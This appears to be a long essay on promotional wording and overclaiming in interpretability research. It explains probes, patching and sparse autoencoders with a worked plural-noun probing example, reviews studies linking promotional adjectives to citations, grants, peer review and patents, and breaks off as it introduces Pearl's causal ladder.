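# Promotional wording and inflated claims in interpretability research

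## What counts as hype, and what interpretability papers report

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings. An automatic training process chooses those settings, so the people who build a network usually cannot say how it arrives at a given answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the field as trying to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing what they output. Much of the work is motivated by safety. Researchers hope that examining a model's internals will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour that tests of its outputs would miss.

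Interpretability experiments produce numbers, such as a classifier's accuracy or a change in a word's probability, which authors then describe in words. They can describe the same accuracy as "we could predict X from the model's internals" or as "the model understands X". Anyone who plans to rely on a safety monitor has reason to care which claim the experiment supports. People tend to call the stronger claim hype, but the word covers several faults, and a sentence can have one without the others.

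Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability", the name of the field's busiest branch. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, while the loosest covers all AI interpretability research. Another classifies a paper by who wrote it, regardless of method.

### What the methods observe

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word in a sentence. The basic methods of interpretability research all work on these activations.

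A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. They measure its accuracy on examples outside its training data, which tests whether the activations correlate with the property. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output, so the model may not use the property at all.

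Activation patching is an intervention in which researchers run a model on "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is", copy an activation from the Italy run into the France run, and check whether the output shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome". If it does, the patched component matters for the difference between the two prompts. The method does not identify components that handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

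A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries at a time in a large learned dictionary. They observe which entries each text activates and how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. The match can be poor. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

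Researchers use the word "feature" for a dictionary entry of this kind, or more generally for a direction in activation space that they associate with a concept. They observe that the direction is active on certain text, such as text about bridges. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of the term.

A circuit is a set of components that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. They disable or swap components and observe how the model's performance on a chosen task changes. They check whether the circuit alone approximates the full model, and whether it includes unnecessary parts or omits important ones.

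Researchers have to interpret each of these observations to draw a conclusion about how a network works, and their interpretations can be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues, who include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write that conflating hypotheses with conclusions has been common in the field.

### Five terms

Promotional language, or hype in the narrow sense, is subjective or exaggerated wording that makes research sound more important, novel or rigorous, such as "unprecedented" or "groundbreaking". In *Hype or not?*, Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) study grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. They first classify an adjective as potentially hype if it carries a positive judgement and can be deleted or replaced without losing meaning. Context also matters, so they count "meticulous" as hype in "meticulous selection" of papers but not in "meticulous hemostasis"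 (careful control of bleeding in surgery), which is a technical phrase.

A hedge, such as "may" or "suggests", limits a writer's commitment to a claim. A booster, such as "clearly" or "demonstrates", raises the certainty the writer expresses. Both concern certainty, whereas promotional adjectives concern value. Batalo and colleagues make the same distinction, but they class "clearly" as a hedge. It is a booster because it raises the expressed certainty.

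Spin is reporting that makes results look better than they are, through emphasis, omission or interpretation. An overclaim is a statement that goes beyond the evidence offered for it, whatever its tone.

Whether a sentence overclaims therefore depends on its evidence, so nobody can detect overclaiming from the wording alone. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* instead compares each press release with the journal article it is based on. It counts a release as exaggerated if it contains stronger advice, stronger causal statements or stronger claims about humans than the article. This method requires only the two texts, but it misses any overclaim that the release copies faithfully from the article.

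### One result, written six ways

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train a linear probe (which only computes a weighted sum of activations) on one layer of a language model to predict whether a noun is plural. Half the nouns in the test sentences are plural, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe is right 85% of the time.

As a control, they also give each noun in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cats" always gets A and "tables" always gets B, and train the same kind of probe on those labels. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe can only recognise each word and memorise its label, but it still scores 80%.

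The control is modelled on one in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which defines selectivity as the real score minus the control score. The paper's probes sorted English words into 45 part-of-speech tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real tags, at 97.2%, but scored only 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. The invented probe has a selectivity of 5 points, so much of its 85% could come from memorizing words.

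A muted report of the result would run like this:

> A linear probe on one layer's activations predicted whether a noun was plural with 85% accuracy on a balanced test set. The same kind of probe reached 80% on randomly assigned labels, so much of the score may come from memorising words. The activations may still carry some information about grammatical number.

Now change one thing at a time.

- Promotional adjective added: "with a remarkable 85% accuracy".
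- Hedge removed: "These activations carry information about grammatical number."
- Stronger verb: "This layer encodes grammatical number."
- Mental term: "The model knows whether a noun is plural."
- Failed control left out: the muted report without its second sentence.

The word "remarkable" adds emphasis to the report without changing any of its figures. A reader may think 85% is not remarkable, but no experiment could settle that.

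Whether the hedge can be removed depends on what "carry information" means. If it means that someone can predict grammatical number from the activations better than by guessing, then 85% against 50% establishes the claim, and the hedge is unnecessary. If it means that the activations mark plurality separately from the identity of the word, 5 points over the control is weak support, and the sentence without the hedge is an overclaim. The writer should have specified the meaning instead of hedging.

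"Encodes" has the same two readings and suggests the ambitious one more strongly. A specialist may mean only that a probe can recover the property, but other readers will think the network stores and uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a similar case, in which a probe predicts from activations whether a model will refuse a request. They argue that the result supports the claim "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal". In the terms of Judea Pearl's causal ladder, the probe provides evidence only of association. On the ambitious reading, then, "encodes" is an overclaim, even if it happens to be true. A language model may well use grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are", but the probe experiment doesn't test whether it does.

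"Knows" has a wider range of meanings, from the weak claim that information is decodable to the strong claim that the model has something like a belief, which no accuracy score could establish. It also changes the subject of the claim from one layer's activations to the whole model.

The version without the control contains only true sentences and keeps both hedges in its final sentence. It is still the version most likely to mislead readers, because it leaves out the one number that would have led them to discount the 85%. This omission is spin, even though the text uses no promotional words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a simple example of the mechanism, in which a probe can memorize that "walk" goes with the tag "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

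None of the five altered versions is outright false. To make one false, the writer would have to change 85% to 95% or claim that the probe had passed its control.

The evidence suggests that a failed control counts against a probing claim but is not decisive. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, unlike in real English, and that the best strategy for such a task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind control tasks that a probe's success with random labels comes from the probe alone. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so it must also depend on the activations. The 80% therefore weakens the plural-noun claim without refuting it, which is a reason to report the number and discuss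 what it means. Omitting it is harder to justify. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, in badly designed experiments, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones, and *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus since then that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

Some recent work does report its controls in full. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successes from failures among a model's internal states at points along a written chain of reasoning. A probe could score well just by detecting how far along the chain a state comes from. The researchers therefore trained one set of control probes on labels that depend only on position, and another on real labels shuffled among the states at each position. They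 report each probe's margin over its controls, so readers can see how much of its score position doesn't explain. Against the shuffled labels, the margin was positive for all 50 probes at the layers covered in the main text, averaging 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Hard cases

Batalo and colleagues had three annotators judge sentences from the grant applications, and in the final tally 36% of the sampled uses of "novel" were hype. Under their guidelines, "novel" can be hype even when it is accurate. "Discovered a novel gene" counts as hype because a discovery is already new, but "uses a novel approach" does not, because the sentence would lose information without the adjective.

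"The first to show" makes a claim that anyone can check, and if the claim is true, the phrase is neither subjective nor exaggerated. The annotators judged "first" promotional in only 34% of its uses, partly because the word often just marks order, as in "the first weeks of therapy". A priority claim can be true but so narrow that it interests nobody, such as "the first to show this with a linear probe in the sixth layer of this model". In the plural-noun example the phrase would be false, because the tags that Hewitt and Liang's probes predicted in 2019 already distinguished singular from plural nouns.

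A claim that goes beyond its evidence is an overclaim even if it turns out to be true. Suppose one team writes "this layer encodes grammatical number" without enough support, and a year later another team patches those activations and the model switches from "are" to "is". The second team has supplied the missing evidence, but the first team still overclaimed. Master and Resnik (2013), writing about biotechnology in *Hype and Public Trust in Science*, regard history as often the best judge of whether a statement was hype or appropriate publicity. That works fairly well for forecasts about a whole field. For a single paper, it would excuse every lucky guess, and readers have to decide what to believe before the follow-up exists.

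The same question applies to adjectives such as "revolutionary". Batalo and colleagues always class the word as hype in their guidelines, though they acknowledge that penicillin was revolutionary. They suggest that the word may not be hype when it is deserved, or that it may still be promotional because it gives readers a judgment they could have reached from the research. The removal test favours the second answer.

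The last hard case is a sentence that hedges but still misleads. "These results may suggest some grasp of grammatical number" is very cautiously worded, but without the control it still points readers the wrong way. Readers can tell from the hedge that the writer is unsure, but not why, or which rival explanation to worry about. *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (Intemann, 2022) describes a larger example from medicine. A 2016 newspaper story on stem cells for stroke explained that the trial had eighteen patients and tested only for safety, and the lead researcher warned against overselling it. But the headline said researchers were "stunned", and the same researcher described a patient in a wheelchair walking again. Six of the eighteen patients had suffered serious adverse effects. Intemann judges that readers would still infer far more than the trial could support.

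### Exaggeration as such, or exaggeration that misleads

Philosophers and communication researchers disagree about what makes something hype. One camp treats it as a property of the message. *The hype effect*, an experiment on AI news, defines hype as a framing strategy that involves exaggeration or amplification, and leaves open whether it is harmful. Master and Resnik describe a continuum from publicity confined to known facts to predictions with no factual support, with hype increasing along the way. They accept some hype because it attracts investment and students. Both gloomy and hopeful predictions can be hype. Blame is a separate question that depends on intent, so a careless forecaster is less culpable than a dishonest one.

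Intemann defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of benefits, or of the evidence for them, and calls unduly pessimistic exaggeration alarmism. Intemann thinks exaggeration alone is not a fault, because scientists go beyond their data whenever they generalise. Whether it is inappropriate depends on value judgements about which goals of communication matter most to the audience (such as accuracy, help in making a decision, or enthusiasm) and about how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of being wrong. Grant reviewers, for example, have the expertise to discount exaggerated claims, which most patients lack.

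Hype can also be implicit. Intemann discusses press coverage of platelet-rich plasma, an injection popular with injured athletes. Most of the articles didn't claim that science supported the treatment, but they quoted famous users and left out that the existing evidence suggested no benefit for a variety of sports injuries. The plural-noun report is implicit hype in the same way, because it leaves out its control.

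Interpretability gives Intemann's view some support that the medical cases do not. "This layer encodes grammatical number" may be harmless at a workshop where everyone understands "encodes" to mean "a probe can recover it". In a briefing for a regulator deciding whether a probe for deception can serve as a safety monitor, the same verb encourages an inference that the experiment never tested. A definition of hype based only on the message would have to classify both uses the same way.

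This account makes hype very hard to count. Intemann accepts this, and criticises studies that tally mentions of benefits against mentions of risks as if the ratio could settle the matter. Even the narrower task of identifying promotional adjectives is difficult. Batalo's three annotators had a six-step guide and only eleven adjectives to consider, but they at first disagreed on 119 of 550 sentences, and 13 remained unresolved after discussion. Nobody could also assess audiences and the consequences of error for a hundred thousand abstracts. Large studies therefore count words, which is a poor guide to harm. A word count would flag "a remarkable 85%" but not the report with the missing control, which is much worse on Intemann's account.

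## How common promotional adjectives are, and what authors gain from them

Most large counts of promotional wording in science use the same list of 139 adjectives. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, compiled it from grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Other researchers have since used it, or lists based on it, to count promotional adjectives in medical papers, general science journals and machine learning abstracts, and compared the counts with citations and funding decisions.

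### How the lexicon was made

Millar and colleagues studied only the adjectives in the abstracts of 901,717 applications that the NIH funded between 1985 and 2020. They chose adjectives because writers use them for most evaluations and software can identify them reliably. The frequency of 1,888 adjectives differed between 1985 and 2020 by more than chance would explain.

A linguist and a biomedical researcher screened these candidates independently. They discarded technical terms, then read sentences from 2020 abstracts that contained each remaining word, covering every sentence for rare words and a large sample for common ones. They judged a use promotional if they could delete the adjective, or swap in a neutral one, without changing the information in the sentence. A word went on the list if more than 30% of its uses were promotional. The two coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of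 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The 139 remaining adjectives fall into eight groups. Some stress a project's importance ("critical"), novelty ("unprecedented"), rigour ("robust"), scale ("vast") or usefulness ("scalable"). Others praise the researchers ("renowned"), express the writer's feelings ("exciting") or dramatise the problem ("dire").

The 30% threshold means that up to 70% of a listed word's uses may be neutral. The list also favours words that became more common. An adjective that applicants used promotionally at the same rate in 1985 and 2020 was never a candidate, and the coders had no sentences to judge for one that had fallen out of use by 2020. Some of the measured rise in promotional wording in grant applications therefore comes from how the words were chosen, so a rise in other kinds of text is better evidence that such wording has become more common.

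To get a rate per 100 words, researchers count every occurrence of a listed word, divide by the total number of words and multiply by 100. A 200-word abstract that contains "novel" twice and "robust" once has a rate of 1.5. Biomedical studies often report occurrences per million words instead, and dividing that figure by 10,000 gives the rate per 100 words.

### Counts in biomedicine

In the grant abstracts, 130 of the 139 adjectives became more common and nine became rarer. The share of abstracts containing at least one of them rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, put the adjectives' combined frequency at about 6,000 per million words in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020.

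Adjectives of all kinds made up 10.4% of applicants' words in both years, so the promotional ones replaced others. Some also replaced other promotional adjectives, with "critical" and "key" rising as "important" and "major" declined.

Promotional wording is less expected in papers, which are supposed to report results, than in grant applications, which are meant to sell a project. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, searched 2.39 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research for the 139 words on the list and found that 133 had become more common since 1985. Over the whole period, the listed words made up 2.79 million of the abstracts' 462 million words, or 0.60 per 100 words, which is slightly more than one per abstract.

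The percentages in these studies make the changes in wording look much larger than they are. "Scalable" rose by 19,964% in the papers, but it was so rare at the start that this added only 22 occurrences per million words, or one in roughly 235 abstracts. "Novel" rose by only 803%, but this added one occurrence in about every ten abstracts. The average rise of 1,404% gives both words equal weight, so it mostly reflects changes in rarely used words.

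Millar and colleagues suggest that the tone of papers comes partly from that of grant applications. For 114 of the 139 words, yearly frequency in papers had a moderate or strong positive correlation with yearly frequency in applications. The NIH used 138 of the words in its own funding announcements, and in one from 2020 it asked applicants to discuss how they would keep producing "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research". Researchers who have to promise such work may well reuse the wording when they write it up. But any two series that rise for 35 years will correlate, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other.

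Millar and colleagues report an earlier count by Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), which found that positive words such as "robust" and "innovative" increased almost ninefold between 1974 and 2014 in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Negative words such as "disappointing" rose about 2.6-fold. They chose the words in advance, so the result depends on their choice, but unlike the NIH list, theirs doesn't favour words that became more common.

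### Counts in machine learning

The most direct evidence on machine learning comes from NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, where interpretability researchers also publish. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, a position paper that proposes writing standards for the conference, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) counted what they call sensational language in its abstracts. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or about one more such word in a 200-word abstract.

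Novelty words rose to 2.2 times their 2015 level, and scale words tripled. The total rate rose more slowly among preprints outside machine learning. Many papers still use no such words. Rangarajan and Krishnan found none in their own abstract, which put it at the 20th percentile of NeurIPS abstracts since 1987, so roughly a fifth of those abstracts probably contain none either.

Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, studied a much broader sample of 17 million journal articles published since 2000 in 23 fields. Use of the 139 words rose in every field and accelerated from 2023. Business had the highest rate for most of the period, but computer science now ranks first. The rate is lower in mathematics, though it has also climbed since 2023. The results barely changed when Cunningham and colleagues instead used a list merged from two other studies,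 so the findings do not depend on the particular words in the NIH lexicon.

In *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) found an average of 0.86 promotional words per 100 words in *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

| Abstracts | Years | Listed words per 100 | In a 200-word abstract | Source |
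|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded NIH applications | 1985 and 2020 | 0.6 and 1.3 | 1.2 and 2.6 | Peng and colleagues |
| Papers from NIH-funded research | 1985–2020 | 0.60 | 1.2 | Millar and colleagues |
| Three general science journals | 1991–2023 | 0.86 | 1.7 | Stavrova and colleagues |
| NeurIPS papers | 2015 and 2024 | 1.10 and 1.69 | 2.2 and 3.4 | Rangarajan and Krishnan |

The 2024 NeurIPS rate is the highest in the table, but the comparison is only approximate. Rangarajan and Krishnan included a category for "additional emphasis" that the original lexicon lacks, so they may have counted more words. The change within NeurIPS is therefore more reliable than the gap between NeurIPS and medicine.

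None of these studies gives a separate figure for interpretability. Interpretability papers are a small part of the machine learning totals, so their rate could be well above or below the average. Counting the promotional words would be easy because the lexicon and the abstracts are public, but the result would be harder to interpret.

### How well the words measure hype

Many words on the list also have technical senses. "Significant" was included because it usually meant "important" in the grant applications, but Millar and colleagues acknowledge that in papers it mostly refers to statistical significance. "Stellar" can mean "excellent" or "relating to stars".

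Machine learning uses more promotional adjectives as technical terms than most fields do. A "robust" model keeps working when its inputs change, an "efficient" one needs little computation, and a "deeper" one has more layers. If researchers study robustness more than they used to, the rate of promotional adjectives rises even if no one is boasting. Scale words such as "massive" and "diverse" tripled in frequency at NeurIPS, perhaps partly because models and datasets became larger and more varied. The doubling of novelty words is better evidence of promotion, since few of them name a research topic.

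Counting promotional adjectives by spelling alone would be especially unreliable in interpretability. In the invented sentence "We train a top-k sparse autoencoder on key vectors from the first layer," it would find "top", "key" and "first", a rate of 23 per 100 words, although the sentence promotes nothing. "Top-k" means that only the few largest entries stay active, and key vectors are a standard component of a language model. "The model knows whether a noun is plural" would score zero, although "knows" may overstate what the model does.

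Technical uses of a word do little harm to comparisons over time if they stay equally common. If "first" refers to the first layer as often in 2024 as in 2015, those uses raise both years' rates by the same amount and don't affect the difference between them. But they distort the comparison when the subject matter shifts, as it has in machine learning.

Words without a technical sense are often neutral too. Batalo and colleagues judged about a third of the uses of "novel" and of "first" to be promotional, just above the lexicon's 30% threshold. They judged all 50 uses of each of "groundbreaking", "revolutionary", "unparalleled" and "unprecedented" to be promotional. The share was 82% for "innovative", 68% for both "unique" and "creative", 59% for "latest" and 48% for "emerging".

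In the sample, 73% of uses were hype, but that figure is too high for ordinary text. Batalo and colleagues drew 50 sentences for each adjective, so "unparalleled" counted as much as "novel", which writers use far more often. If only a third of the 3.4 listed words in a typical NeurIPS abstract were hype, that would be about one per abstract.

People find it harder to judge whether a word is promotional in a particular sentence than whether it is often promotional. The coders who built the lexicon reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a word is often promotional. Batalo's three annotators, who judged one use at a time, started between 0.60 and 0.78 and reached at least 0.94 after discussion. A fourth person classified about a hundred of the sentences without seeing the guidelines and matched the agreed labels 82% of the time. Six of the eight hype sentences this person missed contained "latest".

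Batalo and colleagues also tested whether software could identify promotional sentences. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they trained further on the labelled sentences, did best and was right 86% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 83% when given only a short definition of hype. Llama 3.1, an open model from the same year, scored 64% with the same definition, mainly because it labelled too many promotional sentences as neutral. Batalo and colleagues suspect that promotional adjectives are so common in scientific writing that the model classified them as ordinary wording. Newer models may well do better.

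BERT correctly labelled only about four more sentences than the human. Its score also needs a control like the one Hewitt and Liang proposed for probes, because a classifier can do well here by memorising words. A rule that ignores the sentence and gives each adjective its most common label (always hype for "groundbreaking", never for "novel") would correctly label 422 of the 537 sentences, or 79%. By that standard, BERT gained about seven percentage points from reading the context. This makes BERT useful for flagging possible hype in a draft, but it is weak support for replacing human judgement in a large count.

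Batalo's annotators labelled only novelty words in biomedical grants, so their work does not show how well the same systems would tell a promotional "robust" from a technical one in an interpretability abstract.

### Writing assistants and the rise since 2023

The use of promotional words grew faster after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Cunningham and colleagues looked for a connection between this growth and AI writing tools. They used abstracts of known origin to identify the 300 words, such as "delve" and "underscores", that were most over-represented in AI-generated text compared with human text. In computer science and engineering, the frequency of these words more than tripled between 2020 and 2024.

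They then took papers from 2023 onwards in computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics. In each field, they compared the quarter of abstracts with the most AI-typical words with the quarter with the fewest. The first group contained about 30% more promotional words. Relative to the variation between papers, the difference was small to medium, ranging from 0.31 standard deviations in mathematics to 0.51 in medicine.

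Part of this result is circular, because "groundbreaking" is on both lists, so an abstract that contains it scores higher for both AI use and hype. The word is too rare to explain much of the result by itself, but other words may also be on both lists.

The timing doesn't show that writing assistants caused the increase after 2022 either. Promotional wording had been rising in medicine since 1985 and in all 23 fields since 2000, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Machine learning also attracted a lot of money and many newcomers in those years, and more papers competed for the same readers. Authors who use writing assistants may differ from those who don't in experience, first language or topic, and their abstracts might have been more promotional even without the assistants.

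Cunningham and colleagues made the comparison only for the later papers. An easy check would be to repeat it on papers from 2019. People used words like "underscores" before chatbots existed, and if abstracts full of them already contained 30% more hype, chatbots could not be the reason. A stronger test would follow the same authors before and after they started using chatbots.

Some direct evidence suggests that AI writing assistants may contribute to promotional wording. In the data Cunningham and colleagues used, "groundbreaking" is among the ten words that most distinguish AI-generated abstracts from human ones, so the models of that time used at least one promotional word more often than people did. However, this evidence comes from abstracts written by a model, and many researchers use the tools only to polish their own text.

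A rough calculation suggests that AI assistants were not the main cause of the rise up to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that AI had modified 17.5% of computer science preprints in 2024. If AI increased the number of promotional words in each of those abstracts by 30%, the average would rise by about 5%, but the NeurIPS rate rose by 54% between 2015 and 2024. The effect on a single abstract could be larger than 30%, since the comparison groups are impure, but it would have to be several times larger to explain most of the increase. AI use has grown since then, and newer models tend to use different words, so we can't infer much from this about abstracts written in 2026.

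### Citations and attention

Authors who add promotional words may be responding to rewards. In the largest study of papers, Stavrova and colleagues analysed 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. For each abstract, they calculated the percentage of words that were on a list of promotional words and compared it with the paper's citations per year.

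An increase of one percentage point in the share of promotional words, or about two extra words in a typical 180-word abstract, was associated with 14% more citations a year. Adjusting for journal, year, field, abstract length, number of authors and institutions, and how positive the text was overall reduced the figure to 9%. The same increase was associated with 37% more page views on the Web of Science database before adjustment and 14–16% more after. For Twitter mentions, the figures were 12% before adjustment and 4% after.

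Stavrova and colleagues illustrate the result with a paper that has received 15 citations a year for 16 years, and write that adding two promotional words "amounts to an additional 33.6 citations". That number uses the unadjusted 14%, and the adjusted 9% would give about 22. The phrase also suggests that an author could gain the citations by adding the words, but the study only compares papers that different people wrote about different things. Stavrova and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their data cannot establish cause.

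Wording is a weak guide to how often a particular paper is cited. By the statistic Stavrova and colleagues report, wording alone accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in citations, while the model with all the other variables accounted for 44%.

The link with citations has weakened over the three decades, while those with online mentions and most measures of page views have strengthened. Stavrova and colleagues speculate that researchers, unlike the public, became more sceptical after many well-known findings failed to replicate. Another possible explanation is that promotional words stop distinguishing one paper from another when nearly every abstract contains one.

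The study also tested the common advice that women in science should promote themselves more. Papers with a woman as first author contained about 6% fewer promotional words than those with a man as first author. The number was about the same whether the last author, usually the senior one, was a woman or a man. If the advice worked, the gap in citations and attention between men and women should be narrower among papers with more promotional wording. The gap was wider in 10 of 24 statistical models and showed no clear difference in the other 14.

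Women seemed to gain fewer citations than men from using promotional words, though they did not lose any. In the adjusted model, each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 9% more citations for senior authors who were men and about 6% more for those who were women. The software inferred gender from first names and could not classify many Asian names, so the pattern mostly describes authors with Western names.

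### Grants

Grants allow a better comparison because funders keep records of the applications they reject. Peng and colleagues obtained the full text of 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, which accepted 16.8% of them. They adjusted for each applicant's age, gender, publications, citations and previous grants, and for the length and style of each proposal.

Grant proposals with one percentage point more promotional words had 46% higher odds of funding. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of funding was higher by less than 46%. For a proposal with the average 16.8% chance, 46% higher odds would mean a chance of about 23%. The average proposal was 2,859 words long, so one percentage point means about 29 more promotional words, a bigger change than it would be in an abstract.

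Peng and colleagues also report that the predicted chance of funding nearly doubles, from 11% to 21%, between proposals with almost no listed words and proposals with the most. That is a difference of roughly two percentage points in the share of listed words. The paper gives both results in the same sentence, so a hurried reader could easily take the doubling for the effect of a single point.

The pattern also appeared in 3,210 applications from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation. The coefficient there means about 34% higher odds per point, but this estimate is less certain because the sample was smaller.

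According to Stavrova and colleagues, a second study, *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu and colleagues, 2024), analysed more than 11,500 biomedical applications and also found that those with more promotional language were more likely to succeed. Its five authors include all four from the Peng study, so it adds less evidence than a replication by a separate team would.

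To find out why promotional words might work, Peng and colleagues replaced them with neutral synonyms (such as "specific" for "unique") and measured the change with a language model that rates how positive a sentence is. When they replaced every promotional word, the rating fell for about nine in ten of the American proposals. Their "computer-assisted experiment" holds the content fixed, but no reviewer read the altered proposals. The drop was also almost guaranteed, because people had put these adjectives on the list for expressing positive judgements.

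### Reviewers and patent examiners

There is less evidence on peer reviewers. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications*, which publishes many of its referees' reports. They measured promotional wording in each paper's introduction and used software to find and score the sentences in which reviewers discussed novelty.

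They also gave each paper a novelty score based on its reference list. Papers that cite unusual combinations of journals count as more novel, on the theory that new ideas often combine distant areas of knowledge. In the most novel third, more promotional papers tended to get higher reviewer scores. The middle and bottom thirds showed no significant relationship.

For the least novel third of papers, Yang and Zhang estimated that promotion had a slightly positive effect, too small to distinguish from zero. Their regressions therefore don't support the statement in their conclusion that promotion "backfires" for less novel papers.

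The positive result also has problems. A sentence about novelty scored two points if it was plainly approving, minus one if it was critical, and one otherwise. Reviewers could therefore raise a paper's score just by writing more about its novelty, and an introduction that mentions novelty often might prompt them to do so. The study also used the published introductions, which authors may have revised after reading the reviews. Yang and Zhang compared the titles, abstracts and reference lists of 50 papers with those of earlier preprints and found novelty-related content largely unchanged in over 80% of the papers, but they did not compare introductions. All the papers in the study had been accepted, so it cannot show whether promotion helps a paper get accepted.

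Promotional wording was associated with more disagreement among reviewers, but only for moderately novel papers. Yang and Zhang suggest that reviewers of such papers have room for interpretation and so respond more to the presentation. That would fit the idea that wording matters most where the evidence is unclear, but a correlation within one journal is weak evidence for it.

The association is reversed for patents. *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (2026) covers nearly three million applications to the US patent office. Applications with more promotional language scored higher on measures of novelty, including later citations, yet examiners rejected them more often. Promotional language may sway examiners less than grant panels because examiners compare applications with earlier inventions and look for reasons to refuse them, while grant panels choose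 among proposals for work that hasn't been done yet.

### Persuasion or better work

Promotional words may bring rewards by persuading readers that a project matters, or at least by catching their attention. Alternatively, researchers with better or more novel results may describe them in stronger words, and the results earn the citations. Both could be true, and so could less flattering explanations. Authors in fashionable fields may pick up the fashionable adjectives along with the citations, and experienced applicants may know both how to write a good proposal and which words a funder likes.

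The adjusted figures give some support to the second explanation. The citation advantage shrank from 14% to 9% once Stavrova and colleagues accounted for a few crude differences between papers, such as journal and year. They had no measure of research quality, and accounting for that too might shrink the advantage further or eliminate it.

Novelty is the only aspect of quality that these studies measured. In Peng and colleagues' data, proposals with more promotional words had higher novelty scores, again based on unusual combinations of references, but those scores did not predict funding. Novelty in this sense therefore cannot explain the link between wording and funding, because it would have to be related to both.

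Yang and Zhang found that a paper's novelty was barely related to how much it promoted itself. Novelty had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the introduction devoted to promotion and 0.02 with promotional words, so it accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in either. However, the novelty score was based on reference lists, which are a poor guide to how original an idea is. An interpretability paper could introduce an important method while citing only the usual machine learning conferences. Reviewers may also have recognised merits that the score missed.

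The patent result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of either explanation. If promotional words persuaded every kind of evaluator, or reliably marked applications that deserved to succeed, examiners should have accepted more of the applications that used them. Examiners may be more likely to reject novel inventions, whatever words the applicant uses. It is also possible that promotional wording helps with readers looking for something exciting and hurts with readers looking for faults.

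Researchers can separate the effect of promotional wording from that of research quality only with an experiment in which readers judge the same research in two wordings, as medical researchers have done for spin in cancer abstracts. None of the studies of citations, grants, reviews or patents did that. If promotional words cause extra citations, the effect is probably smaller than 9% per point, because simple adjustments removed much of the association.

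The evidence is even weaker for interpretability research. The citation study covers three general science journals, mostly in the natural sciences, and the grant studies are largely biomedical. Most machine learning researchers publish at conferences, their readers find papers through preprints and social media, and most abstracts now use the same few promotional words. Authors in this field may gain more from writing "unprecedented", or they may no longer gain anything because so many already use it.

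## Verbs and articles that claim more than the method shows

An interpretability paper can avoid all 139 adjectives in the promotional lexicon and still overclaim by using verbs such as "encodes" and "computes", or even the word "the", to imply something the experiment didn't test. Researchers published two audits of this problem in 2026. In the larger one, Joshi and colleagues used Judea Pearl's causal ladder to compare the wording of each claim with the experiment behind it.

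### The causal ladder

Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, sorts questions into three rungs. The lowest is association, or what tends to occur together. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain. The next is intervention, or what happens when someone changes something. Pushing the barometer's needle back up doesn't prevent the rain. The top rung is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether yesterday would have stayed dry if the wind had come from the east.

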